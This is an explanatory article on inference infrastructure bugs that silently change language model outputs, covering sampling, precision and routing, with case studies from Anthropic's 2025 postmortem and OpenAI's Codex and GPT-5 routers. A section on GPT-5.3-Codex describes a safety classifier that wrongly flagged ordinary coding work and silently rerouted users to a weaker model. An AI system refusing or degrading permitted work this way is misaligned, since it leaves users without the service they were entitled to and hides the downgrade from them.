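# Inference infrastructure bugs that silently change language model outputs

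## How a request becomes text, and what can change while the weights stay the same

An inference infrastructure bug is a fault in the hardware or software that runs a trained language model. Training sets the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that define it, and *inference* means running the model to produce output. The *serving stack* is everything else between a user's request and the returned text, from the web server down to the chip. A fault in the stack can change what users receive even when the weights stay the same.

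A model's weights define a calculation that scores every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The output also depends on which text goes into the calculation, which chip runs it, how coarsely that chip rounds, and how the software uses the scores to choose the next piece. All of these can change while the weights stay the same.

### From the user's line to a batch on a server

When a user types a line into a coding assistant, the *harness*, the product software around the model, adds much more text to it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex puts the user's line last, after tool definitions, general instructions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the name of the current directory. OpenAI's server then arranges the main pieces in its own order and adds a system message that the harness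 does not control. On each later turn, Codex sends the conversation again, along with the output of every command the agent has run. Once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Most of the text the model receives therefore doesn't come from the user, and a change to any of it can change the answer.

The serving software translates this prompt into *tokens*, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word in the model's fixed vocabulary. A *router* then decides which server, or in some products which model, handles the request. The rule can be very simple. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the one used in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine that can run several copies of a model side by side. For each copy, vLLM multiplies the number of waiting requests by four, adds the number of running ones, and picks the copy with the lowest score.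 It would pick a copy with no requests waiting and 16 running, which scores 16, over one with two waiting and ten running, which scores 18. The score doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so the rule presumes that the copies are interchangeable.

The chosen server processes the request together with others. To produce a single token, the chip has to fetch the entire model from memory, and *GAUSS* (2026), which presents a simulator of language model serving, explains that doing this for one user at a time uses the chip inefficiently. Engines therefore group requests into a *batch* and read the weights once for all of them. Early systems waited for the slowest request in a batch to finish. Modern ones use continuous batching, in which finished requests leave and waiting ones join after every token, so the other requests sharing the chip may change from one token to the next. Gordic writes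 that vLLM joins all the texts in a batch end to end into one long sequence. Keeping users' requests separate then depends on correct position numbers and masks, which stop each request from using its neighbours' tokens.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

The model now works in two phases. In *prefill* it processes the whole prompt and produces the first new token. In *decode* it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each in a new pass, and each new token is added to the input for the next pass. Generation stops when the model produces an end token, the answer reaches a length limit, or the engine finds a stop phrase that the user or the product has set.

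Decode would be very slow if the model had to reprocess the whole text at each pass. In every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. Attention compares the newest token with the keys of all earlier tokens and mixes in their values, weighting each value by how well its key matches. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the engine stores them in the *KV cache* and reuses them. *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) notes that prefill and decode therefore strain the hardware differently. Prefill is one large matrix computation, while decode mostly waits on memory. Some operators run the two phases on separate machines and send the cache from one to the other.

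The cache is large enough that its memory needs careful management. If a model has 80 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each made up of 128 two-byte numbers, then one token takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up about 33 gigabytes. By default, vLLM allocates this memory in blocks of 16 tokens. It keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request and returns them to a common pool when the request ends. If a new prompt opens with the same tokens as an earlier one, vLLM finds the old blocks by a hash (a short fingerprint of the tokens) and reuses them. If the table points to the wrong block, the chip will still compute with the numbers stored there.

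### Kernels, compilers and number formats

Small programs called *kernels* do the arithmetic, each performing one operation, such as attention, on an accelerator chip. *LLM-Emu* (2026) describes the serving engine as sitting between the web interface and libraries of kernels, and handling admission, scheduling, memory and output. Engineers write some kernels by hand. A *compiler* generates others by translating a general description of the model into instructions for one type of chip, merging or reordering steps to save time. A company that serves a model on both Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs therefore runs the same weights through different machine code.

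These programs store numbers in formats that differ in precision. The format *fp32* uses 32 bits per number and keeps about seven significant decimal digits. The 16-bit format *bf16* covers the same range of magnitudes but keeps only two or three digits. It halves the memory traffic and chips process it faster, but it rounds more coarsely. Near 20, bf16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so 20.01 and 20.04 both become 20. If those are the scores of two candidate tokens, fp32 preserves the ranking and bf16 produces a tie. Engines mix the two formats. In vLLM, for example, the sampler, which picks each token, converts the scores to fp32 before adjusting them, but this cannot restore digits that an earlier bf16 step dropped.

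### From scores to a chosen token

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the vocabulary has only four tokens: "Paris", "located", "the" and "Lyon". The model returns a raw score for each, called a *logit*, and here the logits are 4.50, 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, and *T* is the *temperature*, which the user or the product sets. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Their logarithms are the *logprobs*, which some services return on request. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so at *T* = 2 the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.65 and that of "Lyon" rises to 0.17. A lower temperature sharpens it, and at *T* = 0.5 the probability of "Paris" exceeds 0.99.

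Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Otherwise, the sampler draws a token at random, usually after removing the unlikely ones, because a vocabulary holds many thousands of them and their small probabilities add up. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In both cases, the sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the draw to a dart thrown at a line made of pieces of different lengths, where truncation deletes the smallest pieces and stretches the others to fill the gap.

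| Sampling rule | Paris | located | the | Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1, no cut | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Greedy | 1 | out | out | out |
| *T* = 1, top-k with *k* = 2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | out | out |
| *T* = 1, top-p with *p* = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.06 | out | out |
| *T* = 1, top-p with *p* = 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 | out |
| *T* = 2, then top-k with *k* = 2 | 0.79 | 0.21 | out | out |
| *T* = 2, then top-p with *p* = 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

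Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, so top-k keeps the same two at every temperature. Top-p depends on the tokens' probabilities, which temperature does change, and *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) points out that this makes the order of the two steps matter. vLLM applies temperature first, so with *T* = 2 and *p* = 0.95 it keeps all four tokens, and "Lyon" has a 7 percent chance. An engine with the same weights and settings that applied top-p first would keep only "Paris" and "located", and could never return "Lyon".

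Small shifts of this kind matter more in a long answer, because the sampler makes hundreds of draws to produce it. If each draw independently has a 1 percent chance of producing a bad token, the chance of at least one bad token in 100 draws is 63 percent.

The logprobs a service returns may not reveal such a shift. By default, vLLM computes them from the raw logits, before applying penalties, temperature or truncation. If one of those later steps goes wrong, the logprobs stay correct, and the only sign of the bug is that the chosen token sometimes has an unusually low logprob.

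After the sampler chooses a token, the engine converts it into text and sends it to the user, often piece by piece as the model generates the answer.

### Silent errors

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) classified 929 bugs from five open-source engines and found that 65 percent caused crashes. But of the 664 bugs that appeared while an engine was starting up or serving a model, 121 produced unexpected output instead. The engine kept running but returned garbled characters, incoherent sentences, endless repetition, or an answer that differed from the one the same model gave elsewhere.

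A *silent error* is a fault that changes or degrades output without a crash, an error message or an alert. (Liu and colleagues reserve the term for hidden internal anomalies, of which they found 12. Most of their "unexpected output" bugs are silent errors in the wider sense.) Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, collected 90 silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, another open-source engine, and analysed the 70 that developers had resolved. The commonest symptom, at 43.8 percent, was text that looked valid but scored lower on standard benchmarks. The causes lay all over the stack:

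- 30.6 percent in the engine's own logic
- 25.5 percent in the code or settings that define the model
- 24.5 percent in kernels
- 19.4 percent in numerical precision

Both studies draw only on reported bugs, so they miss silent errors that nobody noticed. The true share of silent errors is probably higher.

*EKKA* describes a bug that affected Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, when it ran under vLLM. The model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, dropped by nearly 30 percent, with no error or warning. Asked for the price of a sandwich order, the model under a reference implementation added 15, 3 and 2 and got $29. Under vLLM it worked out the same three prices correctly, but then added 15, 15 and 15 and got $100. A reader who saw only the second answer would conclude that the model was bad at arithmetic. The developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before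 they found the bug in the attention code.

A silent error differs from an outage, in which users get an error or no answer and operators usually know within minutes. It also differs from a new model version, in which the weights change and the company normally announces a new name or date. It is harder to distinguish from a deliberate attempt to save money. A company could send requests to a smaller model, store the weights in fewer bits, or cut the amount of reasoning before each answer, and users might notice the same effects as from a bug. The two differ in intention, and the evidence about intention comes mostly from the company. When users suspected Anthropic of such savings in 2025, the company replied in an incident notice that "we never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

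Some cases fall between deliberate changes and bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports on three changes to the product software of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one of which concerned reasoning effort. The changes did not affect the model's weights or the API. Anthropic made them deliberately but presumably did not intend to make the product worse.

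Standard web service monitoring misses silent errors. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, recommends watching latency, traffic, errors and saturation (how full the system is). Operators commonly count errors by HTTP status code, where 500 marks a server failure and 200 a success. But a server can return a 200 with the wrong content, so the faulty sandwich answer would have counted as a success. Google warns that only end-to-end tests, which check the response itself, detect this.

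Latency charts are also poor at revealing wrong output. Operators of language models track the time to the first token and the time between tokens, and a sampler takes as long to return "Lyon" as "Paris". Among 102 bugs with faulty output text, Liu and colleagues found 15 in which answers were unusually short or far too long. Enough such answers would shift total response times, but a wrong figure in an answer of normal length would not. An end-to-end test is also harder to write for a language model than for a shop's checkout page, because many different answers may be acceptable and the sampler can return a different one each time.

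The best-documented case of silent errors in a commercial service occurred at Anthropic. In August and early September 2025, users of its Claude models complained of worse and inconsistent answers. The company eventually traced these complaints to three overlapping bugs, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* summarises as a routing error, a server misconfiguration that corrupted token generation, and a compiler fault in top-k selection. The bugs degraded answers on and off for several weeks, although the weights did not change.

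## Requests sent to the wrong server

The first of Anthropic's three bugs was in routing. A routing bug can do harm only if the servers behind a single model name differ, and at a large provider they nearly always do.

### Why one model runs on different servers

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company offers Claude through its own API and the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It runs the models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and gives capacity and geographic spread as the reasons. Using all three chips gives a company more suppliers to buy from, and servers close to users respond faster. Some customers also require their data to stay in a particular country or region.

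Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, and Anthropic says it has "strict equivalence standards" so that users get the same quality from all of them. Philipp Schmid, who works on developer relations at Google DeepMind, wondered in a comment quoted by InfoQ whether the flexibility of using several kinds of chip was worth the harm to Anthropic's development speed and its customers.

Context length is another reason to run different servers. A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can take in at once. On 12 August 2025 Anthropic raised Claude Sonnet 4's context window from 200,000 tokens to one million. Anthropic has not published the model's architecture, but in the 80-layer example used earlier, the KV cache would take up about 66 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens and about 328 gigabytes for a million. The larger cache would not fit on any single accelerator chip of that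 year. Most requests are far shorter, so it makes sense to have a separate pool of servers for the long ones. Willison (2025), in *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context*, noted that he had not seen Anthropic vary its prices by context length before.

A router in such a system has to account for how busy each machine is, how long the request is, which pools have room for it, which version of the model each server has loaded, and where the customer's data may go. A mistake about length causes an error only if the prompt is too long for the server. A 600,000-token prompt fails on a server configured for 200,000, but a 2,000-token prompt fits on a server configured for a million, and the server returns an answer with a normal status code. The Sonnet 4 bug was silent because it sent short requests to servers configured for long ones.

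### The Claude Sonnet 4 context-window bug

On 5 August 2025, a week before the million-token window became publicly available, some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests started going to the servers Anthropic had configured for it. At first this affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, and the share stayed low for more than three weeks.

On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads work across machines. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong pool, twenty times the original share. Anthropic does not say how the change had this effect. The new long-context pool may have had little work of its own, in which case a rule that favours short queues, like the one in vLLM, would have kept sending requests to it.

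The damage varied enormously by platform:

| Where users reached Sonnet 4 | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| All Sonnet 4 requests, at first | about 0.8% misrouted |
| All Sonnet 4 requests, worst hour (31 August) | 16% misrouted |
| Claude Code | about 30% of active users had at least one message misrouted |
| Amazon Bedrock, from 12 August | peak of 0.18% of requests misrouted |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI, 27 August to 16 September | under 0.0004% of requests misrouted |

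The starting dates for the two cloud services probably reflect when each one got long-context servers. Weights & Biases' *Claude Sonnet 4 Expands to 1 Million Token Context* reported on 12 August that long context was available on Anthropic's API and on Bedrock, and that Vertex AI would follow. The difference in how often the bug occurred on each platform also explains why customers could disagree sharply about whether anything was wrong. On Vertex AI, it affected less than one request in 250,000, so a customer who sent 1,000 test prompts would have had at most a 0.4 percent chance of hitting it at least once.

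Anthropic deployed a fix to the routing logic on 4 September. The rollout finished by 16 September on Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI, and by 18 September on Bedrock. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident page for these problems, listed the bug as resolved in a 9 September update and dated it from 5 August to 4 September. By the postmortem's dates, some requests could still have gone to the wrong servers for a week or more after that update.

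The postmortem doesn't explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. This is its largest gap, because a server that can handle a million tokens should have no trouble with two thousand. In *Anthropic full postmortem*, a commentary thread written the day after publication, Kellogg (2025) guessed that those servers ran a "differently mid-trained model", meaning one with extra training for long texts. If he is right, the misrouted users got answers from different weights under the same model name, and the case falls partly outside the usual definition of an infrastructure bug.

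The method used to extend the context window could also be the cause. Engineers often rescale the position numbers that mark each token's place in the text, and some versions of this technique slightly reduce accuracy on short texts. A long-context server might also store its KV cache in a coarser number format to save memory. Anthropic has not published anything that settles the question. The company repaired the router but has not mentioned repairing the servers, which suggests that they were working as designed. If so, customers who used the million-token window on purpose may also have been getting somewhat worse answers. Kellogg appreciated the detail in the postmortem but called it "the minimum level of transparency", and the complaint seems fair on this point.

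### What sticky routing does to the averages

Some users fared much worse than the percentages suggest, because Anthropic's routing is *sticky*. After a server handled a request, follow-up requests were likely to go to the same server. Engineers usually design routers this way so that each new turn can reuse the previous turn's KV cache, which is stored on that server.

Suppose 100,000 users each send 50 requests, 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong pool, and every misrouted request gets a bad answer. (The last assumption is too pessimistic, but it keeps the sums simple.) If the router places each request independently, the chance that a given user gets at least one bad answer is

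$$1-(1-0.008)^{50}\approx 0.33$$

If the router instead makes one choice per user and keeps to it, 0.8 percent of users get 50 bad answers and everyone else gets none. The expected total is 40,000 bad answers out of five million in both cases, but they fall on very different people:

| Bad answers out of 50 | Users, each request routed independently | Users, whole session on one server |
|---|---|---|
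| 0 | 66,900 | 99,200 |
| 1 | 27,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 5,300 | 0 |
| 3 to 49 | 800 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 800 |

With independent routing, a third of users see something odd, and most of them see it only once. They'd probably put it down to chance, and asking again would nearly always help. With sticky routing, 800 people have a bad model all day. Asking again in the same session doesn't help, and almost everyone they complain to says the model works fine.

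A quality score averaged over all requests is the same in both situations and barely drops in either. If misrouting cuts the success rate on some task from 80 percent to 60, then misrouting 0.8 percent of requests lowers the overall average from 80 percent to 79.84. Even in the worst hour, with 16 percent of requests affected, the average falls only to 76.8 percent. To find the 800 affected users, an operator would have to break the score down by server or by session.

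Anthropic's wording ("likely") implies that its routing was sticky, but not perfectly. If each follow-up request has a 10 percent chance of being newly assigned to a server, only about 4.6 percent of users in the example get any bad answers, and they get about nine each on average.

The 30 percent figure for Claude Code also suggests that routing was strongly sticky. A coding agent sends a new request after each command it runs, so a regular user can easily send 500 in a month. If each request were routed independently, even the initial misrouting rate of 0.8 percent would have affected 98 percent of such users at least once. If each session were instead assigned to a server once, reaching 30 percent would take about 44 sessions at 0.8 percent, or only two at the worst hour's rate of 16 percent. Light users and people who mostly chose other models would also lower the figure, so it is consistent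 with sticky routing but doesn't prove it.

### Older hardware in the Codex fleet

In the Sonnet 4 case, the router sent requests to servers they weren't meant for. Even when a router works as designed, some users can get worse answers if machines that its designers believed to be equivalent are not. OpenAI found a mild case of this in October 2025 while investigating complaints that Codex had got worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported for the Codex team that the investigation had found several smaller causes, including hardware, but no single large one.

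Two kinds of evidence pointed to it. The team ran *evals*, fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, separately on each type of hardware that served Codex, and noticed "slight performance issues" on some of the older machines. They also trained models to relate hourly user retention, roughly whether people kept using the product, to a list of facts about their requests:

- the language model and the version of the Codex command-line program
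- the user's operating system and subscription plan
- the time of day
- the cluster of servers and the type of hardware that handled the request

If people served by one type of chip leave more often than others with the same plan and software version at the same time of day, the chip may be at fault. Nobody has to judge whether an answer was good, so this comparison can use all of a service's traffic. But people stop using a coding tool for many reasons, such as finishing the job. Chip type can also correlate with other factors. If the older chips are mostly in one region, for example, slow connections or local working hours could look like a hardware fault.

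Tibo claims only that the eval result "found some support" in the retention analysis. That is modest evidence, but the two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the result somewhat more credible. The report doesn't give the hardware, the size of the difference, the share of requests affected or the cause. OpenAI removed the older machines from the fleet, which works even if nobody finds the cause, provided the company can spare the capacity.

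The team also changed the `/feedback` command in Codex so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it. Without that link, engineers can't tell from a complaint whether the bad output came from a faulty machine or from unlucky sampling.

### Routers that choose between models

In some products the router picks the model as well as the server. A routing mistake can then lower quality much more, because the models differ by design.

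OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 with a router of this sort, called the autoswitcher. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* says it assigned each prompt to one of four variants (regular, mini, nano and pro), with an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems. It failed on the first day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the autoswitcher had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", so "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". A news article, *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*, reported that the system kept defaulting to weaker variants unless users added phrases like "think harder" to their prompts.

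Altman gave no figures for how long the failure lasted or how many requests it affected. Users could not easily diagnose it because they had no earlier experience of GPT-5 to compare with, and a strong model behind a broken router looks much like a disappointing model. The fallback probably also made the fault harder to notice. While the autoswitcher was down, ChatGPT kept sending requests to some variant instead of returning errors as it would in an ordinary outage.

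In the company's response, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman promised more than a repair to the switch. The company would also change the "decision boundary", which separates prompts that get a stronger model from prompts that don't, so that users would get the right model more often. This implied that the router had also been making poor choices while it was working. He also promised to show more clearly which model had answered and to make it easier to turn on thinking manually.

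In early 2026 a router sent Codex users to a weaker model, this time as a safety measure. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex that February. Its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, says this was the first launch the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out, so it added safeguards as a precaution.

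*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes two safeguards. The model is trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, and a separate classifier checks the conversation for suspicious activity. When the classifier finds any, the system sends the whole request to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at both cyberattacks and ordinary programming. After repeated flags, the system can send all of a user's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user verifies their identity or the restriction ends.

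The rerouting was deliberate, but the classifier also flagged people who were doing nothing suspicious. Vaughan counts dozens of such reports on Codex's public issue tracker, including one from someone competing in a machine learning contest and another from someone cleaning up a user interface. Code for logins, cookies and network protocols was a common trigger because it resembles the code an attacker would write.

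For a while, users had no clear way of knowing that this had happened. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News post, describes a user who had been working with Codex since the morning of 12 February when it suddenly became much slower and had a "very different feeling". The user switched on detailed logging and found that the response came from `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. The same log entry gave the status as "completed" and the error as "null". The user later added that the rerouting had come back even after identity verification. At about the same time, according to a message quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company was still only planning to notify users of the rerouting.

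False flags of this kind also tend to affect the same users repeatedly, because the classifier reacts to what a person is working on. A developer who maintains a login system may trigger it often, while a colleague who works on page layouts never does. The escalation to whole accounts makes the problem worse. As with Sonnet 4, an average over all users would understate the problem for the people affected.

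The log included the model's name, so a suspicious user could check it. That wouldn't have worked for the Sonnet 4 bug, because the misrouted requests presumably carried the correct model name. Vaughan also warns companies with compliance duties that their sessions may run on a model other than the one they configured, and that their audit records should allow for this.

OpenAI handled flagged requests differently in its API, where they would fail with the error code `cyber_policy`, according to company documentation quoted in the same forum thread. An error is more disruptive than a weaker answer, but the developer knows about it at once. The Codex products later gave users some notice too. By GPT-5.6, an OpenAI help page described a message telling users that a request needs extra safety checks, which can take time, and that they can retry with a faster but possibly less capable model.

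## Errors in arithmetic, compilation and token selection

Anthropic's other two bugs occurred after a request had reached a suitable server, in the last steps of generating a token, when the chip turns scores into probabilities and the sampler uses them to pick a token. Both came from changes that Anthropic deployed on 25 and 26 August 2025 to servers running Google's TPU chips. Neither bug affected customers who used Claude through Bedrock or Vertex AI.

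### Thai characters in English answers

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to its TPU servers. According to Anthropic, a speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context. Some people who asked a question in English found "สวัสดี", a Thai greeting, in the middle of the answer. Other answers contained Chinese characters, or code with obvious syntax errors.

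Top-p sampling is meant to exclude improbable tokens, and Anthropic uses it, usually with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999. But it filters tokens using only the probabilities it receives, even if those are wrong. Suppose the fault raises the probability of the Thai greeting from one in a billion to 0.3. The greeting then passes the filter, and the sampler picks it about three times in ten.

Anthropic has not published the setting or explained how the optimisation went wrong. The symptoms suggest that the promoted tokens were largely unrelated to the surrounding text. A multilingual model's vocabulary contains many tokens from other scripts, so an arbitrary token will often look foreign in an English sentence and will usually break a program's syntax. An arbitrary English word could presumably appear too, but a reader would be more likely to mistake it for clumsy writing.

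The company also did not say how often this happened. Even a very low rate would have been a nuisance for people using coding agents, because agents produce so much text. If the fault corrupted one token in 10,000, at least one bad token would appear in about 5 percent of 500-token answers and 99 percent of 50,000-token coding sessions.

Anthropic published its first account on 29 August, nineteen days before the postmortem. According to the notice, copied in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), some Opus 4.1 requests received worse answers from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August. Anthropic attributed this to "a rollout of our inference stack" and listed the symptoms as "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling in Claude Code". The models and dates match the TPU corruption, so this was almost certainly the same event, although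 the notice doesn't mention foreign characters. The trouble with tool calling also fits, because an agent calls a tool by writing a command in a strict format, and one stray token can make the command invalid.

Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, calculated that the Opus 4.1 fault lasted 56.5 hours. He thought the notice deserved attention because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

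The fault may have affected Opus 4 users for longer than the postmortem implies. The postmortem gives 28 August as the end date for both Opus models, but in its notice of 29 August Anthropic wrote that it was still "in the process of rolling it back" for Opus 4. The notice did not mention Sonnet 4, which kept the bad configuration until 2 September, five days after Anthropic had repaired Opus 4.1. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

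### Rounding and the likeliest token

The second TPU bug had a longer history. To apply top-p, the sampler has to sort the tokens by probability. Claude models are too large for one chip, so Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips or more, which leaves the probabilities on different chips. The chips then have to exchange data to sort them.

In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Decoding is greedy at that setting, so the sampler should always have returned that token. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the fault to mixed number formats.

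Claude's next-token probabilities are in bf16. The part of a TPU that compares and sorts numbers works natively in fp32, so a program that stays strictly in bf16 has to keep converting back and forth. *XLA*, the compiler that translates such programs into TPU instructions, can save time by leaving some numbers in fp32. The `xla_allow_excess_precision` setting controls whether it may do this. An older copy of TensorFlow's source code, which included XLA, has the setting on by default, with the description "Allow xla to increase the output precision of an instruction."

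Extra precision does no harm in a single operation, but errors can arise when two operations handle the same scores at different precisions. Suppose tokens A and B have logits of 10.02 and 10.00. Between 8 and 16, bf16 can represent only multiples of 0.0625, because it drops the eighth binary digit after the leading one, as PyTorch's precision tutorial demonstrates. It therefore rounds both logits to 10.00.

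| Format | Logit of A | Logit of B | Likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 10.02 | 10.00 | A |
| bf16 | 10.00 | 10.00 | tie |

The tie itself hardly matters. If these were the only two tokens, A would have a probability of 50.5 percent in fp32 and 50 percent in bf16, a difference no reader could notice. Rounding differences of this size occur all the time in a healthy service.

The difference matters much more if one part of the sampler uses the first row of the table and another part uses the second. Suppose the sampler first records the highest score and then discards every token that scores lower. The first step runs in fp32 and records 10.02. The second step reads the bf16 copies, finds A at 10.00, and discards it. This can happen even when no other token scores close to A, because rounding alone puts A below the recorded maximum. Real sampling code is more complicated, but Anthropic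 describes the same result, in which different operations had different tokens as the most likely and sometimes the most likely token was dropped from consideration.

On 11 August 2025 Anthropic merged a code change that contained a minimal program reproducing the December fault. The engineers used the program to establish that the compiler had been working as designed. The setting permits this kind of mismatch, so the error was in the sampling code, which relied on all its steps using the same numbers.

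### The rewrite and the deeper fault

Once Anthropic's engineers knew the cause, they rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and better handle probabilities near the top-p threshold. They also removed the December workaround because it no longer seemed necessary, but it had been masking another fault, in an operation called *approximate top-k*.

This operation finds the most probable tokens approximately, because exact selection is slow on TPUs. A TPU does nearly all its arithmetic in units built for multiplying matrices, while comparisons run on a much weaker unit. *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the method, calculated how many non-matrix operations a chip can perform for each score before they slow the matrix multiplication. For scores computed from lists of 128 numbers, the limit was about 16 on Nvidia's A100 and four on Google's TPU v4,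 and exact selection needs more than that.

Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025), in *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K*, timed top-k selection on a later chip, the TPU v5e. They selected the top 2 percent of certain internal values in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, during training. Compared with the matrix multiplication that produced the values, exact selection took 27 times longer and approximate selection took nine times longer. Picking tokens uses the same operation for a different purpose, so the ratios won't carry over exactly, but they show why an engineer would accept an approximation.

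The approximate method deals the tokens into *L* bins, keeps only the best token in each bin, and sorts the survivors. A token is lost only if a better one lands in the same bin. If the tokens fall into bins at random, the token ranked *j*-th survives with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right)^{j-1}$$

With 761 bins, the second-ranked token survives 99.87 percent of the time and the 40th-ranked token 95 percent of the time. The top-ranked token always survives because it is also the highest-ranked in its bin. The chip sorts 761 numbers, whereas an exact method might have to process 100,000.

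Anthropic relied on this property, which should have confined any errors to the least likely tokens, where they would hardly affect the text. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop even the most likely token. This was a *miscompilation*, meaning that the compiler translated a correct program into machine code that did something else. When engineers ran their test program on an ordinary processor, it gave the right answer.

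Ties can't explain such results, because they can cause a swap between equally likely tokens but not the loss of a token that is clearly the most likely. According to the documentation for JAX, the Google library that provides the operation, tied values may be returned in any order, and when a tie straddles the cutoff, the implementation determines which of them are included.

The bug was hard to study because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after the faulty one, and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic doesn't explain this in detail, but it is plausible given how such compilers work. XLA produces separate machine code for each size of input, so a batch of 16 requests and a batch of 17 may run different code. It also merges neighbouring operations to save time.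 Samaga and colleagues, for example, describe merging the first stage of top-k with the matrix multiplication before it. If an engineer adds a command to print an intermediate result, the compiler may no longer be able to merge the two operations, and the engineer would then be examining different code from the code that failed.

A user has no control over any of this. Since other people's requests join and leave the batch after every token, whether a given token came out right could depend on how busy the server was at that moment. (Anthropic's statement that it never reduces quality because of server load is about its intentions, and this bug doesn't contradict it.)

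### Which models, and when

For the second bug, the postmortem's summary dates the sampling change to 25 August, but its detailed account gives 26 August, which is why accounts of the bug differ by a day. The later date is probably correct, because Anthropic's incident page also dates the effects from 26 August.

| Bug | Model | Period in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted probabilities | Opus 4.1 | 25 to 28 August |
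| Corrupted probabilities | Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August, perhaps a day or two longer |
| Corrupted probabilities | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Approximate top-k | Haiku 3.5 | 26 August to 4 September |
| Approximate top-k | Opus 3 (probable) | 26 August to 12 September |
| Approximate top-k | Sonnet 4 (possible) | 26 August to about 5 September |

Only the effect on Haiku 3.5, a small and cheap model, is certain. It ended on 4 September according to the postmortem, and on 5 September according to the incident page. InfoQ reported that it lasted almost two weeks, which is too long by either date. Anthropic reversed the change for Opus 3 after noticing that users' complaints about that model were consistent with the bug.

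On 9 September, Anthropic's incident page listed Sonnet 4 among the models the bug had affected. By the time of the postmortem, engineers had tried at length to reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 and failed, and the company wrote only that it believed some requests might have been affected. It reversed the change on that model as a precaution. If the bug did affect Sonnet 4, the model had all three of Anthropic's bugs at once from 26 August to 2 September, including the routing error at its worst, and its users would have reported several unrelated symptoms that week.

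To fix the miscompilation permanently, Anthropic worked with Google's compiler team. It also replaced the faulty operation with exact top-k, which its engineers had found during the investigation was no longer prohibitively slow. They moved some additional operations to fp32 and accepted a small loss of efficiency from these changes.

The repair also changed the output slightly, because the set of tokens just inside the top-p threshold can differ a little under exact selection. Anthropic advised that in rare cases users might benefit from adjusting their top-p setting. Customers who had tuned top-p under approximate selection had chosen a value that depended partly on the approximation.

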